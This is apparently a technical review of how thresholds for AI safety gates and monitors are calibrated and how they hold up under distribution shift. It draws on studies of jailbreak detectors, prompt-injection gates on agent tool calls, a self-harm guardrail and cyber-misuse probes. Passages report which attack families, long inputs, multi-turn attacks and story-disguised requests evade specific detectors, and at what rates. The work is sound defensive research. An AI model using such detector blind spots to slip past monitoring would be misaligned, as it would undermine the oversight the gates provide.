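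Adding a second condition after calibration causes a related problem. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps clinicians check AI-written medical summaries by flagging source sentences that are both important and missing from the summary. The target is to leave at most 15% of true omissions unflagged. When only the importance threshold was calibrated and an uncalibrated test for whether the sentence was missing was then added, the system left 19% to 50% of omissions unflagged, depending on the data set. Each extra condition for a flag can add misses but not remove them, so an operator has to calibrate the conditions together.

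The denominator of the loss also matters. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a gate can pass every message and still meet a 1% limit on the share of all messages that are both harmful and passed. In Chen and Li (2026), *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, the limit applies to the share of all math problems on which a model submits a wrong answer. On the Omni-MATH benchmark, with a cap of about 4,000 tokens per problem, calibration reduced that share from 30.3% to 5.8%. But the model then answered only about 22% of the problems, so roughly a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong.

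An average error rate can also hide failures in the most dangerous cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied gates on AI agents' tool calls, where an attacker may use text in a web page or email to change an argument of the call. A changed email body may be harmless, but a changed recipient or payment account may not be. If such "target" fields make up a share p of all fields, an overall error limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p among them. In the study, target fields were about 12% of all fields, so a 1% overall limit allowed an error rate of up to about 8% in those fields. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, a gate with a 10% overall limit had an overall error of 2.9% but passed every attacked target field.

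### The total variation bound

If the scores of harmful inputs shift, the guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a loss between 0 and 1,

expected loss after the shift ≤ α + TV(old, new).

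A miss is the event that the score falls below the threshold, so shift can't change its probability by more than the distance between the two distributions, which is the largest change in probability for any event. An operator who knew that this distance was at most 3 percentage points could calibrate to a 2% miss rate and still guarantee a rate of at most 5% after the shift.

The bound is usually too loose for that. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 1.36 gives a 5% miss rate. If the harmful mean falls from 3 to 2, the total variation distance is 0.38 and the bound is 43%, while the true miss rate is 26%. If the mean instead rises to 4, the bound is still 43%, but the true miss rate is 0.4%. The bound is the same in both cases because the distance measures how much the scores changed, not whether the change hurts the gate. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar gap when they gradually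 added noise to a detector. A fixed threshold for one type of field stayed within its 2% limit until the distance reached about 0.41, where the bound would have allowed 43%.

The measured shift also depends on whether texts or scores are compared. If attackers reword every request, the old and new texts may not overlap at all, yet their scores could have the same distribution. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) therefore states its bound in terms of prediction errors instead of the raw data. But the distance between scores can also overstate the effect of a shift. If a system rounds old scores to even thousandths and new ones to odd thousandths, the distributions don't overlap and their distance is 1, though the miss rate at any threshold has barely changed.

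The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance avoids this problem because it measures only changes in the share of scores below a threshold. It is the largest difference between the old and new shares over all thresholds. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example where the total variation bound can't support any useful guarantee but Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances support 90% coverage, which here means a 10% error limit.

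Both distances are hard to use because the operator has to know them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls total variation impractical to estimate without the two probability densities. For a miss-rate limit, estimating either distance directly would require new examples known to be harmful. With 500 of them, the standard 95% margin for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is about 6 points, even if the operator knows the old distribution exactly. A 5% limit would then become at least 11%, even if the distribution had not shifted. The operator would do better to run the gate on those 500 examples and measure the miss rate. At a 5% miss rate, the margin is about 2 points.

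### Reweighting the control set

A known change in the mix of inputs allows a more precise correction. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each control example a weight w(x), the density ratio, which is how many times more common that input is in new traffic than in old. For an input x, the threshold is the highest t for which

(weight of control examples scoring below t + w(x)) / (weight of all control examples + w(x)) ≤ α.

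If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule. Otherwise, the threshold depends on the input the gate is evaluating, because that input's weight is in the formula.

Take the earlier example in which the subtler kind of harmful input grows from a tenth of the total to half. With 100 control examples, the 90 familiar ones each get a weight of 0.56 and the ten subtle ones a weight of 5. A standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

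(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which is 36 here. For a 5% limit and a new input of the subtle kind, the threshold drops to the lowest score in the control set, typically around −0.5, and the gate flags about 69% of harmless inputs. Most of that cost comes from the detector. With unlimited control data, a 5% miss rate on the new mix would still require flagging about 61% of harmless inputs.

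Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, aiming for 90% coverage, meaning that the prediction intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals had 90.2% coverage without a shift. After the experimenters changed the mix of test inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting by the true density ratios raised it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits because the effective sample size was smaller.

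The method assumes that the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. This assumption also lets a gate operator estimate the weights without labels. A miss-rate limit needs the density ratio among harmful inputs, but unlabeled traffic gives only the ratio among all inputs. If the chance that a given input is harmful hasn't changed, the two ratios differ only by a constant, which cancels in the formula. This works only if the control examples are a labeled sample of old traffic. In a set deliberately built to be half harmful, the chance that a given input is harmful differs from that in traffic.

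A change in the definition of harm also violates the assumption. Bedi and colleagues set their thresholds using labels from GPT-5, then had two clinicians label a small sample. On 15 doctor-patient conversations, the share of omissions left unflagged was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's. Reweighting the inputs could not close that gap, because the documents were the same.

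Weighting also requires that new traffic contain no kinds of input that were impossible in the old traffic, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) restates. If a new attack has no counterpart in the control set, no example can be given more weight to account for it. Weighting prompts doesn't help when a new model release changes a probe's scores, because the prompts are the same and every weight is 1. A pure change in the base rate needs no correction if the operator sets the threshold on harmful examples alone. For other predictors, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points to a separate weighting method for label shift.

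In practice, operators must estimate the density ratios, which can fail badly on safety classifiers, as a later section describes. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines what is lost by estimating them. It considers a question-answering system that must automatically answer at least a share β of new queries, with at most a share α of those answers wrong. This resembles a gate that must pass a minimum share of traffic. The procedure either certifies a threshold or refuses to, using labeled old data to check the error limit and unlabeled new data to check the share answered.

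The procedure certified thresholds in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with the true density ratios, but in only eight with estimated ratios. No certified threshold violated the guarantee in either case. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction accepted thresholds in 40 settings and failed to meet the guarantee in all 40, though it was not designed to guarantee both conditions at once. In one setting, the procedure first certified thresholds at 4,096 examples with true ratios and at 524,288 with estimated ones. The two versions also differed in other ways, so estimating the ratios explains only part of the gap between them.

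Near the limit of what is feasible, halving the remaining margin roughly quadruples the data required. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no valid procedure can reliably certify every feasible case, however much data it has. When they calibrated their procedure on questions about Wikipedia articles and applied it to questions about news stories, it did not issue a certificate. A later diagnosis suggested that the system couldn't answer the required share of questions within the error limit.

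### Frozen thresholds on new data

A threshold can stay within its limit after a shift even though the guarantee no longer applies. Three 2026 studies tested this and got very different results.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested gates that release a language model's output only if a reliability score is high enough, with a limit of 10% errors among released outputs. He applied thresholds set for finding names in newswire text to social media and Wikipedia, and thresholds set for trivia questions to Google queries. He used up to six models per transfer, for a total of 16 tests. The frozen threshold and adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as feedback arrives, each broke the limit in 14 of them.

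Bedi and colleagues tested thresholds across five sets of medical documents, including doctor-patient conversations, radiology reports and scientific articles. They set a threshold on each set and applied it to the other four, for 20 transfers in total. In 19 of them, the average share of omissions left unflagged stayed within the 15% limit. In the other, which applied a threshold from private discharge records to hospital-course summaries, the average was 15.5%.

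Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from six models. They allowed at most 2% of target fields to be both changed by an attack and passed by the gate. They tested frozen thresholds under eight changes of attack or model, each with 725 to 1,346 fields, and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. With a separate threshold for each type of field, the gate passed no target field that an attack had changed, so it stayed within the limit every time.

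| Study | Limit | Error without a shift | Tests within the limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotte | 10% | limit rarely attainable | 2 of 16 | almost no outputs released in those two |
| Bedi and colleagues, omissions | 15% | 2.1% to 10.3% | 19 of 20 | 26% to 72% of source sentences flagged |
| Rahman and colleagues, separate thresholds | 2% | at most 0.3% | 8 of 8 | 31% of harmless fields blocked or changed |

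The main difference is slack, the gap between the error rate before the shift and the limit. Bedi and colleagues set their omission thresholds with a high-confidence rule, which left error rates 5 to 13 points below the limit. For unsupported claims in summaries, they used the average-error rule, which often leaves less slack. On the private discharge records, 12.7% of documents had an unflagged unsupported claim without a shift. Longer documents give the system more chances to miss a claim, and when Bedi and colleagues calibrated on short documents and tested on long ones, the rate rose to 17.5%, above the 15% limit.

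In the bell-curve example, leaving room for shift means flagging more harmless inputs. A threshold of 1.36 misses 5% of harmful inputs and flags 9% of harmless ones. If the limit on misses is 5%, any fall in the harmful mean pushes misses above it. A threshold of 0.67 misses only 1%, and the harmful mean can fall by almost 0.7 standard deviations before misses reach 5%, but the gate then flags 25% of harmless inputs. Rahman and colleagues' gate was even more disruptive. When it rejected every flagged call, agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 35.1% without a defense.

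Kotte's gates had no slack to lose. On the new data, the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of inputs before any gating. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of inputs and the gate releases a share p. Released outputs can contribute at most αp errors, and withheld outputs at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). The gate must therefore withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all outputs. That is 33% when the model is wrong 40% of the time, and 82% when it is wrong 84% of the time. The frozen thresholds withheld too little, or released the wrong outputs.

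This makes Kotte's result weak evidence about shift alone. The models were already wrong on about 36% of the newswire examples and 44% of the trivia questions, and he could certify almost no thresholds at 10% on such tasks. His tests of milder shifts are more informative. When he calibrated on the first 60% of a data set and tested on the rest, frozen thresholds broke the limit in 15 of 25 configurations. Making high-risk examples up to three times as common raised the share of configurations that broke it from 8% to 56%.

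Conformal calibration explains little of the robustness that Rahman and colleagues found. They compared thresholds with and without the conformal correction, using either a single threshold for all fields or a separate one for each field type. Under the eight shifts, separate thresholds always met the limit, with or without the correction. A single threshold met it 58% of the time with the correction and 66% without it. The correction helped more when the agents used tool sets absent from calibration. Separate thresholds met the limit in all 24 of those tests with the correction and in 19 without it, perhaps because the correction makes a threshold slightly stricter.

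Slack didn't help when the scores stopped ranking attacks above harmless fields. Rahman and colleagues simulated attackers who kept the exact malicious value out of the text the agent reads. The AUROC of a detector that looks for copied text fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than chance. With a single frozen threshold, the share of all target fields that an attack changed and the gate passed rose to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating with separate thresholds reduced the average to 0.04%, but the gate blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

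## Testing the threshold on real user traffic

When traffic differs from the control set, an operator can't derive a gate's error rates from that set and has to measure them. The false-positive rate is easier to measure because harmless messages are plentiful. The operator freezes the threshold, scores a random sample of the traffic the gate will screen, and has people review the flagged messages. If harm is rare, the false-positive rate is very close to the number of wrong flags divided by the sample size, so nobody needs to review the unflagged messages.

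An operator with a loose budget can skip the review and use the raw flag rate. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the gate catches three quarters of those, correct flags add 0.075 percentage points to the flag rate. That hardly matters for a 5% budget, but it would use up most of a 0.1% budget.

Even without a shift, the measured rate will rarely equal the budget exactly. Suppose the operator sets a threshold on 200 harmless prompts so that ten of them (5%) score above it, then tests it on 500 new ones. Across possible draws of the 200, the true false-positive rate averages 5.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Measuring that rate on 500 prompts adds a sampling error of about 1.0 point. The measured rate therefore has a standard deviation of 1.9 points and exceeds 9% in about one test in 20. A result of 8% is weak evidence of a shift, while 20% is very strong evidence.

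### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues ran this test on four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals. MTK finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among 1,600 harmless and malicious reference prompts at each layer of the model, and checks for unusual patterns in how they rank. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, the directions in which training on it would push the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect detects signs of refusal in the activations. The fourth is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts. A perplexity detector, which flags improbable text, was the text-only baseline. Each detector ran with four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), for a total of 20 combinations.

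For each combination, they set a threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of curated instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate on Llama 2 stayed close to 5%, so testing on more data of the same kind would not have revealed a problem. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of real users' chatbot prompts.

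On ToxicChat, MTK flagged 11.6% of harmless prompts with Llama 3, 23.6% with Llama 2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. Depending on the model, the probe flagged between 12.4% and 19.8%, the perplexity detector between 12.2% and 17.4%, and GradSafe between 7.8% and 30.4%. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, 16 exceeded the 9% that chance could explain, and most combinations still exceeded the chance limit after correcting for multiple comparisons.

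On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the budget, though HiddenDetect with Llama 3 did so only slightly, at 5.2%. HiddenDetect with Mistral stayed within the budget, at 1.6%. Some WildChat users were attempting jailbreaks, which could have inflated the rates, but removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference.

The Dolly control set has only 200 prompts, so Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether its size caused the excess false positives on ToxicChat. They reset MTK's threshold on ToxicChat subsets as small as the Dolly set. These thresholds were subject to the same sampling error, yet they gave fewer false positives on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did. The excess must therefore come from the kind of prompt in the control set.

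Part of the explanation is that Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts for MTK and the probe. Tehabsim and colleagues had removed exact overlaps, but the control prompts still resembled what the detectors had learned to treat as harmless. The control prompts therefore scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. This can't fully explain the overruns, because the perplexity detector also went well over budget and doesn't use those reference prompts.

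Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat also beat Dolly's on ToxicChat, although neither transferred exactly. An operator without its own traffic, such as one preparing a launch, would therefore do better to set its threshold on another chatbot's logs than on curated instructions like Dolly.

### The price of a new threshold

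Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on a separate 500. The table shows the results for Llama 2, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreak attack.

| Detector | False positives, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False positives after reset | Detection after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
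| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

The reset brings false positives back to roughly 5%, but MTK's detection rate falls by almost 40 points. MTK could not detect 96.5% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate on these users, although someone who took the false-positive rate from a Dolly test and the detection rate from an attack test would have expected it to. Detection fell in every case except HiddenDetect with Mistral, where it rose from 3.7% to 9.4% because the old threshold had been too strict for ToxicChat.

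Losses in some attack families are much larger than the averages. After the reset, MTK on Llama 2 caught 3.4% of attacks in the Zulu family, although its AUROC for that family was 0.90. On Mistral it caught 10.8% of AutoDAN attacks and 12.4% of DrAttack attacks, with AUROCs of about 0.93. On Llama 3 it caught one of 500 SAA attacks, with an AUROC of 0.92. MTK isn't unusual in this, since 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

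The gate caught only 11% of SAA attacks on Llama 2, despite an AUROC of 0.94. If harmless and harmful scores followed bell curves of equal width, a gate with that AUROC would catch 72% of the attacks at 5% false positives. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold, the gate caught all of the attacks, and false positives rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 of the 500 harmless test prompts. Almost all of the attacks therefore scored between the 27th and 38th most suspicious harmless prompts. This is higher than more than 90% of harmless prompts, which explains the high AUROC, but still below the original threshold.

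In such a case, sampling error alone can decide whether the gate works. With 200 control prompts and a 5% target, about one sample in ten would give a true false-positive rate above 7.6%, and the resulting gate would catch the entire family. A plot of detection against the false-positive rate for each family would show the operator this jump, which a single detection rate at the chosen threshold would not show. The operator might then decide that the added detection is worth 2.2 points more false positives.

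The SAA prompts in MTK's public release all contain the same underlying request, which might explain why their scores cluster. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a version of the prompt set with 850 different harmful requests. MTK's detection rates hardly changed. They were 11.2% on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3.

Detection is considerably worse under a stricter false-positive budget. At 1% false positives, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average over the families, although mean AUROCs reached 0.96. MTK's detection rate on Llama 2 fell to 12.5%. The perplexity detector, one of the weakest on average, caught every SAA attack on three of the four models at this budget, so combining it with an internal detector could catch SAA attacks that the internal detector misses.

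### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's scores also depend on its reference prompts, so an operator might try to fix gaps in coverage by changing those prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks, and reset the threshold each time. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts from the same source as the originals. The table gives detection rates at the 5% budget, averaged over three versions of each reference set.

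| Model | SAA, original references | SAA, SAA-like references | Other families, original | Other families, SAA-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

The control replacement left SAA detection near zero on Llama 3 and Vicuna, so the improvement there came from the content of the new references. The repair worked on three models but lowered detection of the other eleven families by 5 to 7 points. On Mistral, it reduced SAA detection and almost eliminated detection of the other families. Randomly redrawing the reference prompts, with the same test prompts, moved SAA detection on Mistral anywhere between 0% and 100%. The random seeds in MTK's public release ranked first or second among 50 by mean AUROC, so results from the released configuration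 probably overstate the method's performance.

The study's attackers submitted published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detector, so a determined attacker would presumably get more past these gates. However, the detection rates count attack prompts rather than harmful outcomes, and many of those prompts would have achieved little. In a manual check of 40 model responses that an automated benchmark had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The four language models are also small and old, and the GradSafe and HiddenDetect results rely partly on adaptations of the original code.

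### A self-harm guardrail in production

A gate can pass the false-positive test and still fail on live traffic. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) describe a self-harm detector built at IBM. They trained it on Reddit posts, with a forum about suicide as the harmful class and a forum for teenagers as the harmless one. It did well on held-out posts. They then ran it on 20,000 prompts and responses from internal chat logs, which five people had labelled.

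| Test | False positives | Misses | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 1.77% | 4.0% | 98% |
| Chat logs | 0.37% | 64% | 30% |
| Chat logs, after retraining | 0.09% | 6.7% | 82% |

Zhang and Ren write that false refusals made such guardrails almost unusable in production, but the false-positive rate on the logs was only a fifth of that on the Reddit posts. The published rates imply that the logs contained 89 self-harm messages, of which the detector caught 32, and that it also flagged 74 harmless messages. Most of the flags were wrong because only one in 225 log messages concerned self-harm, compared with about half of the Reddit test posts. If both error rates had stayed as they were on Reddit, the detector would have flagged about 350 harmless messages, and only 20% of its flags would have been correct. The shift in the scores therefore reduced the number of wrong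 flags.

The miss rate rose from 4% to 64%. An operator who checked only false positives would have concluded that the gate was performing better than planned. Zhang and Ren could measure the misses because their annotators also labelled unflagged messages, which is expensive when only one message in 225 is harmful. They kept only messages on which all five annotators agreed. This made the labels reliable but removed the ambiguous cases, so both error rates were probably higher on the full traffic.

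To find out why the detector missed so much, the researchers used a language model to paraphrase the Reddit test posts. False positives rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%, but misses rose from 4% to 30%. They attribute this to machine-written text lacking cues that the detector had learned from human posts. More than 98% of the paraphrases scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the original, but that doesn't guarantee that each one still expressed self-harm. In one published example, the paraphrase dropped several sentences, including the one about feeling alone.

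To repair the detector, Zhang and Ren ran it on the logs, had people pick out the false positives, and retrained it with these as a third, neutral class. Misses fell to 6.7%, although all the new training examples were harmless. The new examples and the 20,000 test messages came from the same logs, and Zhang and Ren don't describe any step to keep them apart, so the improvement may be overstated. They report only one operating point for each model and no AUROC. Lowering the original detector's threshold might have caught many of the messages it missed, since it could have flagged some 280 more harmless messages before reaching its false-positive rate on Reddit.

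### What developers publish

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic set thresholds for its first generation of classifiers that block requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic searched over pairs of thresholds, one for the prompt classifier and one for the response classifier, and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives: an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a rate of at most 5% on single WildChat prompts, and an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that are hard to tell from harmful ones.

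Anthropic then tested the frozen pair of classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a simpler rule for later systems, setting the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They then measured refusals on production traffic. Their version of the old design, with separate classifiers for prompts and responses, refused 0.073% of production queries. A single classifier that reads the prompt and response together refused 0.038%. A two-stage cascade refused 0.036%, partly because they had set the second stage alone to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and adding the first stage can only reduce refusals.

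All three production refusal rates were below the rate on WildChat, the opposite of what happened with the Dolly thresholds. WildChat consists of real conversations, but it may contain more suspicious ones than Claude's traffic does. Some production refusals were also correct, so the false positive rates were even lower. The error meant fewer refusals for users, but if Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of queries, it could have lowered the thresholds and caught more attacks.

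Cunningham and colleagues' final system combines a probe with a language-model classifier. They tested it in a shadow deployment, in which a gate scores live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Over December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shadow deployment is the best form of user-traffic test because it uses the traffic itself as the sample, and a badly placed threshold doesn't inconvenience users.

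Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the first generation's 0.38%, but the 0.38% is an increase in refusals per conversation. The 0.05% is a share of queries and would probably be higher if counted per conversation. Their own version of the old design refused 0.073% of queries, so the new design accounts for only a small part of the apparent improvement.

A low overall rate can also hide a high rate for a particular group of users. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two language-model classifiers to the same 0.1% on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A chemistry student may therefore see many more refusals than the average user. An operator can check for this by computing the false-positive rate separately for each subject or customer group, but each one needs a large enough sample.

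For Claude Fable 5, which has broader safeguards, the published figures are harder to interpret. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that combines correct and incorrect flags. The company also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Later that month, it trained a new cybersecurity classifier in response to a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say by how much.

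Some of these flags are intentional. Anthropic sets the boundary so that the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, and calls this zone a safety margin. It describes blocks of plainly benign work within that margin, such as debugging, as likely false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives more narrowly, as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A harmless request that Anthropic deliberately blocks could be a false positive under the first description but not the second, so a false-positive rate for such a gate means little without a definition of harmless.

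The reported improvements are relative. In August, Anthropic said that in its testing, a retrained biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

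Anthropic says it verified that the retrained biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no detection rate. So outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from the classifier better separating harmless requests from harmful ones and how much came from a more permissive boundary.

These publications also do not show how a fixed threshold performs over time. Cunningham and colleagues took the production rates for their earlier systems from the first week after deployment, and the shadow test of the final system lasted a month. Anthropic changed the Fable classifiers within weeks of launch, so its later figures are for new detectors, not for an old threshold on new traffic.

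## Testing the threshold on harm the control set lacks

Live traffic rarely contains enough harm to show how a gate handles a kind that its control set lacks. An operator can simulate the problem by holding out a kind of harm it already knows about:

1. Group the harmful examples by kind, such as attack technique, topic, or where the harm appears (a user's message, a document, an agent's tool call).
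2. Remove one kind from everything that shapes the gate, including the detector's training data and the control set.
3. Set the threshold on the remaining examples and freeze it.
4. Score the held-out kind, along with harmless inputs from the same setting, and record both error rates.
5. Reset the threshold on half of those harmless inputs to the original false-positive budget, and measure both error rates again with the other half.

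Resetting the threshold distinguishes a ranking failure from a threshold failure. Suppose the earlier gate, with a threshold of 2.33, misses 25% of familiar harm but 91% of a held-out kind. The new harmful inputs may have a mean score of 1 while harmless ones still average 0, in which case resetting the threshold changes nothing. Or the new attacks may arrive inside documents, where everything scores 2 points lower, in which case a threshold of 0.33 for documents brings misses back to 25%. The frozen threshold gives the same 91% either way, so the operator needs harmless documents as well as harmful ones to tell the two cases apart.

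Resetting the threshold also works only if the gate can apply the new one to documents alone, because a threshold of 0.33 would flag 37% of harmless ordinary prompts. An operator usually knows whether a text came from a user or a document, and how long it is, but not which jailbreak technique it uses or whether it contains a lie.

Many evaluations skip the second step and split pooled data at random. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates a detector's score, using probes for malicious prompts and 18 datasets with 105,000 examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leaving out one whole dataset at a time gave 0.912. Across four models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could score well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came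 from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 89% of the time from the same activations the probes used. Standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not close the gap.

Some of that gap may come from mismatched scales. The AUROC of 0.912 is computed from the pooled scores of many probes, one for each dataset left out. If the probes' scores use different scales, pooling them lowers the AUROC even when each probe ranks its own inputs well.

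### Cyber-misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues included held-out kinds of input when they tested their Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. But the validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold. Under the other two weights, one percentage point of false positives counted as much as ten percentage points of misses.

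Kramár and colleagues also deliberately made the validation and test data differ, so that the threshold would not be tuned to the test. None of the harmless validation prompts involved coding, while all of the harmless short test prompts did. The biggest difference was length. They embedded coding questions and harmful requests in whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The standard training and validation sets had no such inputs. The table shows the error rates at the frozen thresholds.

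| Probe | Misses, short inputs | Misses, long inputs | False positives, short | False positives, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

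The linear probe fails because it averages over all tokens. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token input, so it barely changes the average. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with learned weights that favour the most relevant tokens, but it has the same problem at this length. If each of 20 relevant tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they have 95% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 2% in a 900,000-token one.

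MultiMax has several "heads", each with its own learned weights. It avoids dilution by taking each head's highest value across all tokens and adding up these maxima. But a longer prompt gives more chances for a harmless token to score high. If one ordinary token in 500,000 crossed the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger the gate 0.2% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 83% of the time. The number of heads also mattered, since a smaller MultiMax probe had only 7.8% false positives on long inputs.

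Kramár and colleagues don't report AUROC or a reset threshold for long inputs, so we can only partly tell ranking failures from threshold failures. The attention probe had no false positives on long inputs, which left room for a lower threshold there, and the 20-head MultiMax probe had no misses, which left room for a higher one. Since the gate can measure an input's length, it could apply a separate threshold to long inputs. A separate threshold probably wouldn't fix the linear probe, because its scores are likely to vary more from one repository to another than they change when someone adds a harmful request.

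The rolling-window probe is a compromise between averaging and taking a maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It was not trained on long inputs, yet it missed only 3.0% of long attacks, with 1.2% false positives. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, found a design that did about as well. But its search used some long inputs to compare designs, so long inputs were not fully held out for that probe.

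Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs reduced its miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs, largely because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The retrained probe's weighted average error across all tests was 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for the rolling-window probe and 3.5% for the original attention probe. An operator who saw only the 3.5% average would be unlikely to suspect that the original probe missed 87.9% of long attacks.

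Neither repair carried over to every other kind of attack. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. The attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29% and 36%, respectively. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. But the rolling-window probe missed only 2.4% of attacks that used published jailbreak techniques, though its training data contained none. Whether the training data includes a kind of harm is therefore a poor guide to how often the gate will miss it.

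Broader training data can narrow the gap. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI trained a probe on about a million labelled passages from agent sessions (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, then kept the thresholds fixed.

| Test data | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|
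| Held-out agent sessions | 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.4% of sessions |
| Isolated cybersecurity requests | 78.7% of requests | 5.7% of requests |
| Harmless coding sessions | none to detect | 0.56% of sessions |

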